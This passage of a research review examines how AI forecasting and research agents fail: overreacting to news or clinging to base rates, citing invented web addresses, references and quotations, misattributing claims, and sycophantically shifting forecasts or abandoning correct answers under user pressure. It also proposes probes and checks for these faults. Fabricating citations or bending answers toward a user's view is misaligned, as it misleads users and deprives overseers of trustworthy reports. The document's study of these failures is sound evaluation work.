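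The launch window relayed on social media is a clearer example of overweighting a rumour. The question was whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test of its Gaganyaan spacecraft by 15 September, and it did not. No model gave a launch more than 40% when using only an archive of news and Wikipedia pages, but four gave between 50% and 75% when using web search alone. When the models could search both, only the two Qwen models stayed above 30%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 relied on the rumoured window, seemingly because they preferred the more specific claim, and discounted newer guidance from the head of the programme, which pointed to the end of 2026 or later. A forecaster that simply favoured the latest news would therefore have done better.

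The other two cases, the overestimated film opening and the confusion of two coins, involve neither recency nor rumour. Every model gave at least a 72% chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend, but it took $43.1 million. The models gave at most a 35% chance that any coin bearing Donald Trump's likeness would be released by mid-September. They had the schedule for a gold one, but the US Mint released a $1 coin on a faster, unannounced schedule. Seven of the 11 questions on which search misled the models were about finance, so these cases may not be typical.

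### Patterns that have stopped

FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* describes a case from BTF-2 in which the agent already had the information it needed. The Council of the European Union had amended its nuclear sanctions on Iran in February, April, July and September 2025. In both of two runs, Opus 4.6 gave a 95% chance of another amendment between 15 October and the end of the year, but the next one came in March 2026.

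The September package was a comprehensive overhaul tied to a mid-October deadline, after which the Council had little reason to act again. The agent recorded both facts in its notes and wrote that the package might reduce the need for further action. In its final reasoning, however, it dismissed a pause because a pause "contradicts established patterns". The notes and the final reasoning together are stronger evidence of an error than the outcome alone.

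The same post helps to explain the New York turnout forecast of 25%, which contradicted the agent's own estimate of 1.34 million ballots. No mayoral general election since 2001 had reached 1.3 million, and the agent relied on that record. But those races had been uncompetitive, and in 2025 an independent candidate was courting voters who had been shut out of the city's closed primaries.

FutureSearch's third example is closer to recency bias than to excessive faith in history. Opus gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8% by the end of 2025, projecting from five days of panic in which it had moved 6.5%. An election was six days away, and the peso rose by about 10% the day after it. The post's author believes that agents cling to old patterns more often than they abandon them too readily, but bases this on reviewing failures and gives no counts.

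The same forecaster can make both errors. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used AI models to repeat an experiment in which people forecast demand from past figures. Like the people, the models overreacted when most changes were temporary and underreacted when changes tended to last. A forecaster that gave every new figure the same moderate weight would produce this pattern. Telling it to react less would reduce its overreaction but worsen its underreaction.

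Small models also show both tendencies with news. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) compared six models of up to eight billion parameters with the Metaculus community on 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item. The models generally changed their forecasts too little. The best model matched the direction of the community's forecast (up, down or no change) in 35% of cases. A model asked directly for the direction matched it in 49%, but this fell to 44% when the model saw all the news since the question's start date instead of just the latest item. With all the news, another model predicted more rises where the community's forecast had not changed.

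The comparison probably exaggerates how slowly the models updated. The models gave their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not make small changes. They also saw only the selected news items, while the community could react to everything published.

### How newer agents revise their forecasts

Recent agents do benefit from news as it arrives. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, had twelve models forecast 230 Polymarket events at successive dates. The average Brier score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third when the models could search, but stayed flat when they could not. Every model still trailed the market, which scored 0.498 against 0.546 for the best model. Most of the questions have more than two possible answers, so these scores are not comparable with those for yes-or-no questions.

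Giving the models a notebook with their previous assessment improved the scores of only six of the twelve, so a written record does not clearly stop agents from overreacting or make them cling to earlier assessments. Ye and colleagues also favoured dates when the market had moved or a lot of news had appeared. Their results are therefore better evidence of whether agents respond to important news than of whether they keep their forecasts unchanged when nothing important has happened.

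Agents also revise their forecasts while researching a single question. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracks two trained agents and finds that accuracy generally improved between their first and last recorded forecasts. One gained little accuracy over the last quarter of its research, and both ended more confident than they began. Some useful revisions came from understanding the question better, the reverse of definition drift, as when an agent discovered that only events after the market's creation would count.

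In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) had a GPT-5.4 agent record how much weight it gave each piece of news. The agent calculates a probability from a statistical model, such as one based on a share's volatility, then multiplies the odds by a number for each relevant development. A multiplier of 1.5, for example, raises 40% to 50%. After the outcomes were known, another language model judged the multipliers on questions about share prices. It rated 73% of the directions correct and 66% of the sizes about right, and found that the agent overstated developments much more often than it understated them.

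This is close to a direct measurement of overreaction, but the judge had access to the outcomes, so it could label a multiplier excessive simply because the price later moved the other way. The adjustments also helped on balance, improving the Brier score from 0.098 to 0.094 on 369 questions about whether a value would cross a threshold. The agent sometimes gave news no weight. News of a ceasefire involving Iran was driving a broad market rally, and the agent's search summaries often mentioned it, but the agent included it in only about half of its forecasts for 22 April 2026.

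### Probes that separate the errors

A probe can tell these failures apart by changing one feature of the news at a time and leaving the question alone.

| Change to the material | Sound response | Failure it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Add recent articles that have no bearing on the outcome | No change | Reacting to news merely because it is there |
| Put a newer date on an article whose age does not affect its value | No change | Recency bias |
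| Attribute a claim to an anonymous post instead of the responsible ministry | A smaller move | Rumour overweighting |
| Add articles about something else with the same initials | The same reading of the question | Definition drift |
| Add a fact that ends the process behind a base rate | A large move away from the base rate | Overuse of base rates |

A developer has to run both tests, because a model that never updates on news would pass the one with irrelevant articles, and a model that updates on all news would pass the one with a broken pattern. Repeating older news is another useful check, because a fact already reflected in the forecast should not change it again.

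Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, used false dates to test seven models, the newest from 2024. The models first ranked 100 passages by relevance to a search query. The researchers then dated the passages from 1926 for the top one to 2025 for the last, and asked for a new ranking. The top ten became between 0.8 and 4.8 years newer on average. But the original top ten had the oldest dates, so replacing any of them with a lower-ranked passage would have made the average newer, whatever the reason for the change.

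Fang and colleagues' other experiment avoids this problem. They took pairs of equally relevant passages, added a 1980 date to the one the model preferred and a 2025 date to the other, and found that up to 25% of preferences reversed on average. A developer adapting this test should also swap the dates, to see how many choices change just because the prompt has changed.

A tester could check for overuse of base rates by writing two versions of the Iran sanctions question with the same record of amendments. In one, the September package is routine and more deadlines lie ahead. In the other, it is comprehensive and the last deadline has passed. The forecast should be much lower in the second version, and the tester can check this without knowing what the Council later did. How much lower is a matter of judgement, so testing whether a forecast moves by the right amount requires invented processes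 whose correct probabilities can be calculated.

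## Fabricated and unsupported citations

An AI research assistant may cite a source that does not exist. People often call any faulty reference a "hallucinated citation", but the term covers six different failures, and each needs its own check.

| Failure | What is wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | Nobody published a work with this title | Look up the title in library databases |
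| Invented web address | No page ever existed at the address | Request the page, then look for a copy in a web archive |
| Dead link | The page existed but has gone | The same two steps; the archive has a copy |
| Wrong details | The work exists, but the author, year or journal is wrong | Compare each detail with the database record |
| Invented quotation | The source does not contain the quoted words | Search the source's text for them |
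| Unsupported citation | The source does not say what the report cites it for | Read the source and compare it with the claim |

Strictly speaking, a citation is fabricated only if the assistant invented the reference or its URL. A dead link may have been genuine, because the page could have disappeared after the assistant read it.

*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors found by hand. OpenAI's Deep Research credited a researcher named Kulkarni with a method of training models to write database queries. The paper it linked does describe the method, but Kulkarni is not one of its authors. Gemini 2.5 Pro supported a claim about counting bus passengers by camera with a link to a paper on ResearchGate. The address contained a plausible title and serial number, but the page did not exist.

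### Invented web addresses

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often AI systems cite fabricated web addresses. They took reports that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had written for DRBench, a set of 100 research tasks in Chinese and English, and had a program request every web address in them. An address counted as non-resolving if the site did not respond or returned any error except 403, which many sites use to block automated visitors. The program then looked up each non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The address counted as stale if the archive had a copy from any date, and as hallucinated if it had none.

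Between 3.0% and 13.3% of each system's addresses were hallucinated. The table shows five of the ten systems.

| System | Addresses | Non-resolving | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

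The paper's abstract gives a total of 53,090 addresses for the ten systems, but the counts for the individual systems add up to 23,269. The larger figure probably includes some of the 13 systems that the researchers excluded from the analysis. For three of those 13, every address was classified as hallucinated, which the researchers took as a sign that the systems had not really searched the web.

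Rao and colleagues also report that 10.7% of the addresses cited by the two deep research agents were hallucinated, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. This doesn't show that deep research agents in general invent more addresses, because Gemini's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, which is lower than the average for models with ordinary search. A more informative comparison is within one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a rate of 4.8% with ordinary search and 13.3% as a deep research agent. Gemini's agent also cited more addresses per report, about 113, of which about 15 were hallucinated. OpenAI's agent cited 41, of which one or two were hallucinated.

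About two-thirds of the non-resolving addresses from OpenAI Deep Research had once worked, so the agent probably got them from an out-of-date search index. Four other OpenAI models with search produced a combined total of about 109 non-resolving addresses, and the archive had no copy of any of them. These models may have made up the addresses instead of copying them from search results, but Rao and colleagues could not look inside the systems to confirm this.

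### Errors in the address check

The procedure can both overcount and undercount hallucinated addresses. The Wayback Machine has no copy of many real pages, and if one of these disappears, the procedure counts its address as hallucinated. Some websites return an ordinary-looking page for any address, even an invented one. The invented address then counts as working, or as stale if the archive once saved such a page. Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, but they do not measure how often the archive lacks a page that once existed, so the rates may not be lower bounds.

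They base that description partly on their treatment of error code 403. They used a real browser to revisit 383 addresses that had returned this code, and classed 99.7% as "not dead". However, 84% of the 383 showed only a paywall or a block on automated visitors. Such a page proves that the website is running, but not that the article exists. ResearchGate often returns this code, so the procedure could have missed Gemini's invented paper on bus passengers.

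A working link can also lead to the wrong source. Rao and colleagues recount an early test by Alkaissi and McFarlane (2023), in which ChatGPT gave five medical references with invented titles. The references included ID numbers from PubMed, a medical database, that belonged to real but unrelated papers. A program that only checked whether each number matched a real paper would have passed all five, so a checker also needs to compare the cited title with the title on the page.

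The rates in the researchers' second dataset also depend heavily on such choices. It contains 168,021 web addresses collected while GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions in 32 fields. The share of non-resolving addresses ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and reached 17.4% for Claude in healthcare. GPT-5.1's overall rate was 8.5% assuming all its links to the discussion site Reddit worked, as spot checks suggested, but would be 26.7% if none did. The researchers also took the addresses from the search tools' own records, so a dead link may be due more to the search engine than to the model.

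### References written from memory

Without search, a model has to write its references from memory. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Most of the models were small or mid-sized, and none was its developer's largest. A program looked up the 69,557 citations in three scholarly databases and scored each citation's closest match out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Naser counted any citation scoring below 80 as hallucinated. By this definition, hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

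Many of these citations probably refer to real papers. Naser reports that 58% of them scored between 65 and 79. Another model searched the web for a sample of 75 citations in that range and found 71. If all citations in that range count as real, the rates fall to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and the overall rate falls from 41.7% to 17.4%.

The scoring therefore mixes invented references with real ones that have wrong details. If a model gives the right authors and year for a real paper but garbles its title, for a title match of only 60%, the citation scores 36 + 20 + 20 = 76 and counts as hallucinated. A citation with the exact title and year but entirely invented authors scores 60 + 0 + 20 = 80 and counts as real.

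All ten models did worse when Naser asked for recent papers (74.1%) than when he asked for the most influential ones (55.0%). Naser attributes this to recent papers appearing in fewer training documents or coming out after the model's training cutoff. The differences between fields support this, as the rate was 26.6% for AI, which has a large presence online, and 50.1% for structural engineering. The rates for recent and influential papers are both higher than the overall rate of 41.7%, presumably because the overall rate includes prompts that let the models choose from a supplied list of papers.

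The main prompt may have encouraged the models to invent papers, since it required at least eight citations but allowed only papers the models were confident existed. The control prompt explicitly prohibited citations, so their absence from all 3,030 control responses shows only that the models followed the instruction. It does not support Naser's argument that requests for citations cause fabrication.

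### Why the two sets of rates are not comparable

The hallucination rates of 11.4% for GPT-5-mini without search and 13.3% for Gemini's deep research agent measure different things. Rao and colleagues counted a web address as hallucinated if it led nowhere and had no archived copy, while Naser counted a bibliographic reference as hallucinated if no database record matched it closely enough. A real paper with a garbled title and a working link would fail Naser's check but pass the other one. The models and questions also differed, and only Naser required a minimum number of papers.

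So neither study can show how much search reduces fabrication. To find out, a developer would have to give the same model the same questions with and without search, and check every reference the same way.

### Hallucinated references in published papers

When authors copy a chatbot's references without checking them, the errors enter the scientific literature. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. The study searched for each cited title in two large databases and then in Google Scholar.

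Some references have always failed such a search for ordinary reasons like formatting errors. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the failure rate from before chatbots were common as a baseline, and attributed only the excess to hallucination. This method estimates hallucination across the literature as a whole but can't show whether a particular reference is invented.

By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which specialises in social science and law. Assuming that these trends would continue to the end of the year, the researchers estimated 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. They believe the true number is higher, because they looked only for titles that do not exist. But their estimate would also include references that were harder to match after 2022 for other reasons. The excess was larger in fields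 and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing, which suggests that language models account for much of it.

These percentages are far lower than the models' own rates, probably because authors still find most references themselves and check some of the others. They are not a useful baseline for a research assistant, but they show how poorly human review catches this error. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to publication and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

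Published fabricated citations also make later checks less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented paper can get an entry once someone has cited it. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if there was consistent evidence that several papers had cited it, so they may have missed invented papers that several papers had already cited. An automatic checker should look for the work itself or its publisher's record, and not accept an entry based only on citations.

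### Automatic checking and correction

Rao and colleagues also built a link-checking tool, urlhealth, which requests each page and looks up missing pages in the Wayback Machine. They gave it to three models, which could use it to test and replace their own links while answering 435 questions. The share of links that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

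These final figures include only links the tool confirmed as broken. It could not classify 10% to 20% of links, mainly because the sites blocked it. When the researchers used a browser to open a sample of unclassified links from an earlier run, 8.5% to 13.5% were dead, depending on the model. At those rates, the unclassified links would add about 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points to each model's total. GPT-5.1's improvement is still large, but the claim that under 1% of links are broken is too strong.

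How well the tool works also depends on the model that uses it. In a preliminary test with the small model GPT-5-nano, 7.5% of the links in the final answers were still not live. The model ran the check but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. Even a capable model could pass the check by replacing a dead link with any page that works. Rao and colleagues do not report whether the replacement pages supported the claims, so a developer who uses such a tool needs to test that separately.

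For references without links, Naser suggests asking a model the same question three times and keeping only the papers that it names more than once. A database record matched 88.9% of the papers that a model repeated, but only 28.6% of those that it named once. Keeping only papers that three or more models named worked better, with 95.6% matching a record. However, both filters probably favour famous papers, which models recall best. The median real paper that the models cited had hundreds of citations, whereas the typical paper in these fields has 50 to 100. On a narrow subject, the filters could discard the real but obscure work that the user most needs.

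Automatic checkers can also do worse on real errors than on artificial ones. Rao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark called CiteAudit, whose checking system was right on 97% of generated test cases but 90% of real ones.

Invented quotations should be easier to catch, because a program can search the source for the quoted words, allowing for line breaks and omissions. Rao and colleagues came across such quotations but did not measure how common they are.

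### Citations that do not support the claim

A person or a model has to read the source to find an unsupported citation. Li and colleagues automated this for 100 tasks based on published survey articles. GPT-4o extracted each cited statement, found the most relevant passage on the linked page and judged whether the two agreed. For uncited statements, two Gemini models searched the web and voted on whether each was correct. The systems date from July 2025.

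| System | Cited statements per report | Cited statements that match their source | Uncited statements judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 88.2 | 78.9% | 95.8% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 96.2 | 72.9% | 92.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with search | 14.9 | 73.7% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 6.6 | 59.2% | 96.1% |
| o3 with search | 16.2 | 31.4% | 82.2% |

The average OpenAI Deep Research report contained about 19 cited statements that did not match their source, and the average Gemini report contained about 26. OpenAI's agent runs on o3, which matched its sources only 31% of the time in the researchers' simpler harness, where it was allowed at most five searches or page visits per task. The gap between Deep Research and o3 in that harness therefore doesn't come from the model alone.

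A statement that doesn't match its citation may still be true. Unreachable pages count as mismatches, and an assistant may well link a true statement to the wrong page. The high accuracy of the uncited statements suggests that the assistants often get facts right but fail to source them properly. Readers who follow a bad link can't verify the statement, and the report gives them no way to tell it from a false one.

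Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, separate two kinds of unsupported claim by examining everything an agent retrieved. They call it misattribution when the cited source does not support a claim but another retrieved document does, and fabrication when nothing the agent retrieved supports the claim, even if the claim is true and the cited source is real. They tested six agents on 100 tasks. Two other agents had made especially many errors on most of these tasks, and 25 of the tasks were questions altered to have no answer.

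Depending on the agent, 9.8% to 15.1% of claims were fabrications in this sense, and 7.5% to 21.4% were misattributions. OpenAI's and Perplexity's agents both had a combined rate of about 22%, but two-thirds of OpenAI's errors were fabrications and more than half of Perplexity's were misattributions. A catalogue should record the two separately because a misattributed claim needs a different link, while a fabricated one needs evidence or must be removed. The rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, since the tasks were unusually difficult. They include claims the agents made during their research as well as those in the final reports.

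### Errors by the judging model

Zhan and colleagues tested their automatic checker on two sets of claims with known answers. It was right on 95.2% of general claims and 87.3% of scientific ones. But when most claims are sound, even a fairly accurate checker can raise more false alarms than correct alarms.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and that the checker is wrong about 13% of both supported and unsupported claims. It will flag 87 of the unsupported claims, but also 117 of the 900 supported ones. The measured rate will be 20.4%, about twice the true rate. A developer who knows how often the checker makes each kind of error can correct for this:

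true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

In this example, the result is (0.204 − 0.13)/(1 − 0.13 − 0.13) = 0.10. To estimate the two error rates, people have to label a sample of claims from the same kind of report, because the checker may do better or worse on reports than on a standard benchmark.

The citation may also influence a judging model. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) reports that seven models were 3 to 22 percentage points more likely to deny a true claim when it came with an invented citation. A judging model should therefore receive the claim and the text of the source, without the author's name or the journal's title.

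Wallat and colleagues (2024), cited by Rao and colleagues, found that up to 57% of the citations in answers based on retrieved documents were "post-rationalized", meaning that the model had written the statement from memory and then attached a document that seemed to match. Even a perfect judge that checks only the finished report will pass such a citation if the document happens to agree with the statement. A tester could detect this by changing a fact in the retrieved document and seeing whether the answer changes with it.

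### The age of these figures

All these rates come from models released before mid-2026. The systems in *ReportBench* date from 2024 and 2025, as do those in the main comparison by Rao and colleagues, whose second dataset includes models no newer than GPT-5.1. Zhan and colleagues name the products they tested but not the underlying models, so a developer can't repeat the test on the same versions. The rates are useful for choosing which failures to test for, but they are poor baselines for a model released this autumn.

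*Mr.LHDR* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a newer model, GPT-5.5, on a related problem. The benchmark has 102 questions, each requiring about 12 intermediate conclusions, such as identifying an object in a photograph and then finding its manufacturer. GPT-5.5 gave the right final answer to 43.1% of the questions, but to only 34.3% with every intermediate conclusion also correct, so about a fifth of its right answers had a wrong or missing step. Guo and colleagues scored the conclusions the model stated, not the sources it cited for them.

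## Agreement with what the user already believes

A report can cite every source accurately and still mislead if the assistant has leaned towards what the reader already believed. This is sycophancy, which means shifting an answer towards the user's view by more than that view justifies as evidence. Some shift is often right, because a user's opinion is often evidence. Suppose an official asks whether two governments will sign a trade agreement by December, and adds that she expects them to. If officials in her position say this twice as often when an agreement is coming as when it is not, a forecast of 50% should rise to 67%. Raising it to 90% would be sycophantic, and leaving it at 50% would ignore the evidence her opinion provides.

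As with reactions to news, the outcome will not show which response was right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) therefore judges a model's change of answer by the support available at the time.

### Varieties of sycophancy

An assistant can agree with the official from the start, by giving the agreement a higher probability because she said she expected it. It can also start with an independent forecast and abandon it when she objects. In a longer report, it can quote every optimistic diplomat and leave out the parliament that has to ratify the text. Or it can flatter her by praising the question or her grasp of the subject.

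For a forecast, agreeing with the user at the outset and giving way to the user later matter most, because both change the number. In a policy analysis, biased selection of evidence is more dangerous, since every sentence may be true and the reader can't see what is missing. Flattery doesn't change a probability or a finding, but it may affect how readers treat them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites experiments in which people became more certain of their views after talking to a sycophantic chatbot and rated its replies as better. Flattery was also the main complaint about the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

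A single sycophancy score can't cover all this. *PARROT* (Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark whose separate sycophancy tests correlated only weakly (below 0.3), so a model that passes one may well fail another.

### The BASIL design

To separate the user's influence from the value of the opinion, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, ask a model for the same probability in three versions of a prompt. One version gives only the evidence. Another adds that a person with a common first name believes the outcome will occur, and another puts the same belief in the user's mouth ("I believe"). The researchers compare the answers in log-odds, which give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%:

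user effect = ln[p_user / (1 − p_user)] − ln[p_third / (1 − p_third)]

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 when the prompt contains no opinion, 0.68 when it contains a third party's opinion, and 0.80 when the opinion is the user's. The log-odds are 0.41, 0.75 and 1.39. The third party's opinion adds 0.35, and attributing the opinion to the user adds another 0.63 (both calculated before rounding). If 0.35 is the right adjustment for an opinion of this kind, the forecast should have been 0.68 even when the opinion was the user's.

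Atwell and colleagues showed models part of a negotiation or argument and asked how it would end. They also asked whether an action was moral and whether people in a given country would find it acceptable. The table gives the average shifts in log-odds. The last column gives the shifts when the researchers sampled five answers to each question instead of one.

| Model | Third party's opinion | Extra for the user | Extra for the user, five samples |
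|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

Every model's forecast moved further when the belief was the user's than when it was a third party's. All these extra shifts were statistically significant, but their sizes differed greatly. Starting from 68%, an extra 1.16 in log-odds takes the forecast to 87%, while an extra 0.07 takes it to 69.5%. For Llama 3.2 1B, the result depends heavily on how the researchers collected the probabilities.

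Atwell and colleagues also measure whether the user's opinion makes a model less consistent with its own beliefs. The model states how likely the outcome was before the evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should state. They report that sycophancy increased the error when the model's probability was already too high by this standard, and usually reduced it when the probability was too low. Much of this follows from arithmetic, because they looked at cases in which the user's opinion had raised the model's probability. The calculation also ignores the user's opinion, so even a justified response to it can count as error.

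### Whether a user should count for more

The BASIL comparison gives a user's opinion the same weight as a stranger's. The user's opinion may deserve more weight, since the official in the example may have read the draft agreement and a stranger called James probably hasn't. It can also deserve less, because people who ask for a forecast are usually unsure of the answer and some have a stake in it. If the user has only read the same news as the forecaster, the opinion adds almost nothing. A better test would state what both people know and do for a living, and change only which of them is the user.

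The third party isn't a perfectly neutral comparison either. Atwell and colleagues point out that a prompt mentioning one supporter and no opponents may hint at what the user thinks, in which case the third-party results include some sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues gave four newer models, two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra), multiple-choice questions along with a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. They followed it far more often still when the prompt attributed it to an expert, a reference work or several sources in agreement. When the user and such a source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

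The models followed the user about as often when told that only an independent grader would read their answer. This is evidence against the usual explanation that sycophantic models are trying to please, at least for factual questions. Shapira and colleagues instead see sycophancy as a fault in a useful process, in which models revise their answers in light of new information but give the user's word too much weight.

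A model that is too easily swayed by anyone's opinion can also show only a small difference between user and third party. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B to give probabilities consistent with its own stated beliefs. The extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for the third party rose from about zero to 0.66, so the user's opinion still moved the trained model by 0.78 in total.

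### Forecasts with and without the user's view

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cheating by AI agents, includes the closest thing to a direct test of AI forecasters. Nine current models estimated the probability of uncertain events, with and without a statement of the user's view or financial interest. The score is the change in the average forecast as a percentage of the largest change possible in that direction. For example, if the user expects the event and the average forecast rises from 60% to 64%, the score is 10, because the forecast rose by 4 of a possible 40 percentage points.

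Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 9, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 10 and Kimi K3 scored 20. The highest score was 35. These figures are not the share of sycophantic replies, and they don't measure how strongly users sway forecasts in general, because the researchers chose questions on which forecasts tend to move. The test also has no version that attributes the user's view to a third party, so part of the response to a stated view may be legitimate. Prompts that mention the user's investments are a cleaner test, because owning shares in an AI company is weak evidence of whether the company will succeed and should hardly affect a forecast. However, the published score averages both kinds of prompt.

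No published test seems to give an AI forecaster the user's own probability, such as "I put this at 80%". Such a test would be useful because analysts often have a number in mind before they ask. A tester could extend Jhang's anchoring experiment by attributing the same 80% to a random-number generator, an unknown person and the user. Comparing the resulting forecasts would separate the effects of anchoring, the opinion's value as evidence, and sycophancy.

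The right response to a user's estimate depends on the evidence behind it, and isn't always to move part of the way toward it. Suppose the forecaster and the user both start from even odds and arrive at 70%. If they relied on independent evidence, the combined probability should be about 84%, but if they read the same articles, it should stay at 70%. A prompt that doesn't say where the user's number comes from therefore has no single correct answer, although a forecaster that always adopts the number is clearly wrong.

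### A false claim from an expert

Çelebi and colleagues tested 22 models with a cruder form of pressure. They asked each of 1,302 multiple-choice questions, on subjects from anatomy to international law, twice: once on its own and once with a false claim in the voice of an expert. In the medical questions, for example, the prompt said that an experienced physician was confident that a particular wrong option was correct. The follow rate is the share of questions on which the model's answer matched the false claim. The last column below is calculated from the paper's counts.

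| Model | Follow rate | Right answers abandoned for the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.2% | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4 | 80.3% | 74.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 94.0% | 92.5% |

GPT-4's accuracy fell from 72% to 18% under this pressure, while GPT-5's stayed at about 92%. The probability GPT-4 assigned to the false claims also rose by 0.69 on average.

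The follow rate overstates sycophancy in the better models because it includes questions on which the model had already chosen the wrong option that the expert later named. Such questions account for 35 of GPT-5's 47 matches. Each question has three wrong options, so a model that ignored the expert would still match the expert's answer about a third of the time when it was wrong. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have almost the same follow rate, but Sonnet abandoned right answers twice as often.

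Because the expert was always wrong, a model that never deferred to anyone would score best on this test. In real use, though, a model that is uncertain about a medical question should give some weight to an experienced physician's opinion. The models did tend to defer more where their knowledge was weaker. On 100 harder questions without answer options, GPT-5's follow rate rose to 14%, although its accuracy was slightly higher with the false claims than without them.

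### Pushback after the answer

In a conversation, pressure often comes after the answer and without any reason attached. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked four small downloadable models multiple-choice questions and then replied to every answer, right or wrong, that the user didn't think it was correct and asked if the model was sure. Such a challenge can make a model abandon a right answer or correct a wrong one. If *a* is its accuracy beforehand, *k* the share of right answers it abandons and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects, then:

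change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Pushback therefore improves accuracy only if *a* is below c/(c + k).

The result depended on how much the model could write before giving its final answer. With at most 96 tokens (words or parts of words), Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. Because it had answered 66% of the questions correctly, its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points (0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136). A test that counted only abandoned answers would have rated the longer replies as more sycophantic, even though they were more often right.

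The formula also shows why giving way at the same rate lowers accuracy more as models improve. With the same two rates, a model that was right 95% of the time would lose about 11 points. Lee's models have at most eight billion parameters, so these rates may not hold for larger ones, though the formula still applies.

Apologies are a poor guide to whether a model has changed its answer. OLMo-2, another of the models Lee tested, opened 80% of its long replies with a concession to the user but abandoned only about 20% of its right answers. A tester therefore has to compare the answers themselves.

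A forecast of 60% can't be marked right or wrong when the user objects, so these rates don't apply to it directly. One solution is to ask in one conversation whether the forecast should be higher, and in a separate conversation whether the same forecast should be lower. Neither question contains evidence, so if the forecast rises after the first and falls after the second, the model is yielding to the user. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that makes such changes easier to trace by having the agent record its claims and confidence before it reads the user's reply.

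### Evidence chosen to fit

Batista and Griffiths show that if an assistant picks true examples that fit the user's theory, and the user assumes it chose them fairly, even a perfectly rational user will become more confident without getting closer to the truth.

Suppose several users each think a job-training scheme has a 60% chance of working. If it works, 80% of studies of such a scheme are favourable, and if it doesn't, 40% are. A favourable study should raise the 60% to 75%, and an unfavourable one should lower it to 33%. An honest assistant picks a study at random for each user. If the scheme doesn't work, 40% of the users therefore see a favourable study, and the average belief falls to 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33% = 50%, which is closer to the truth.

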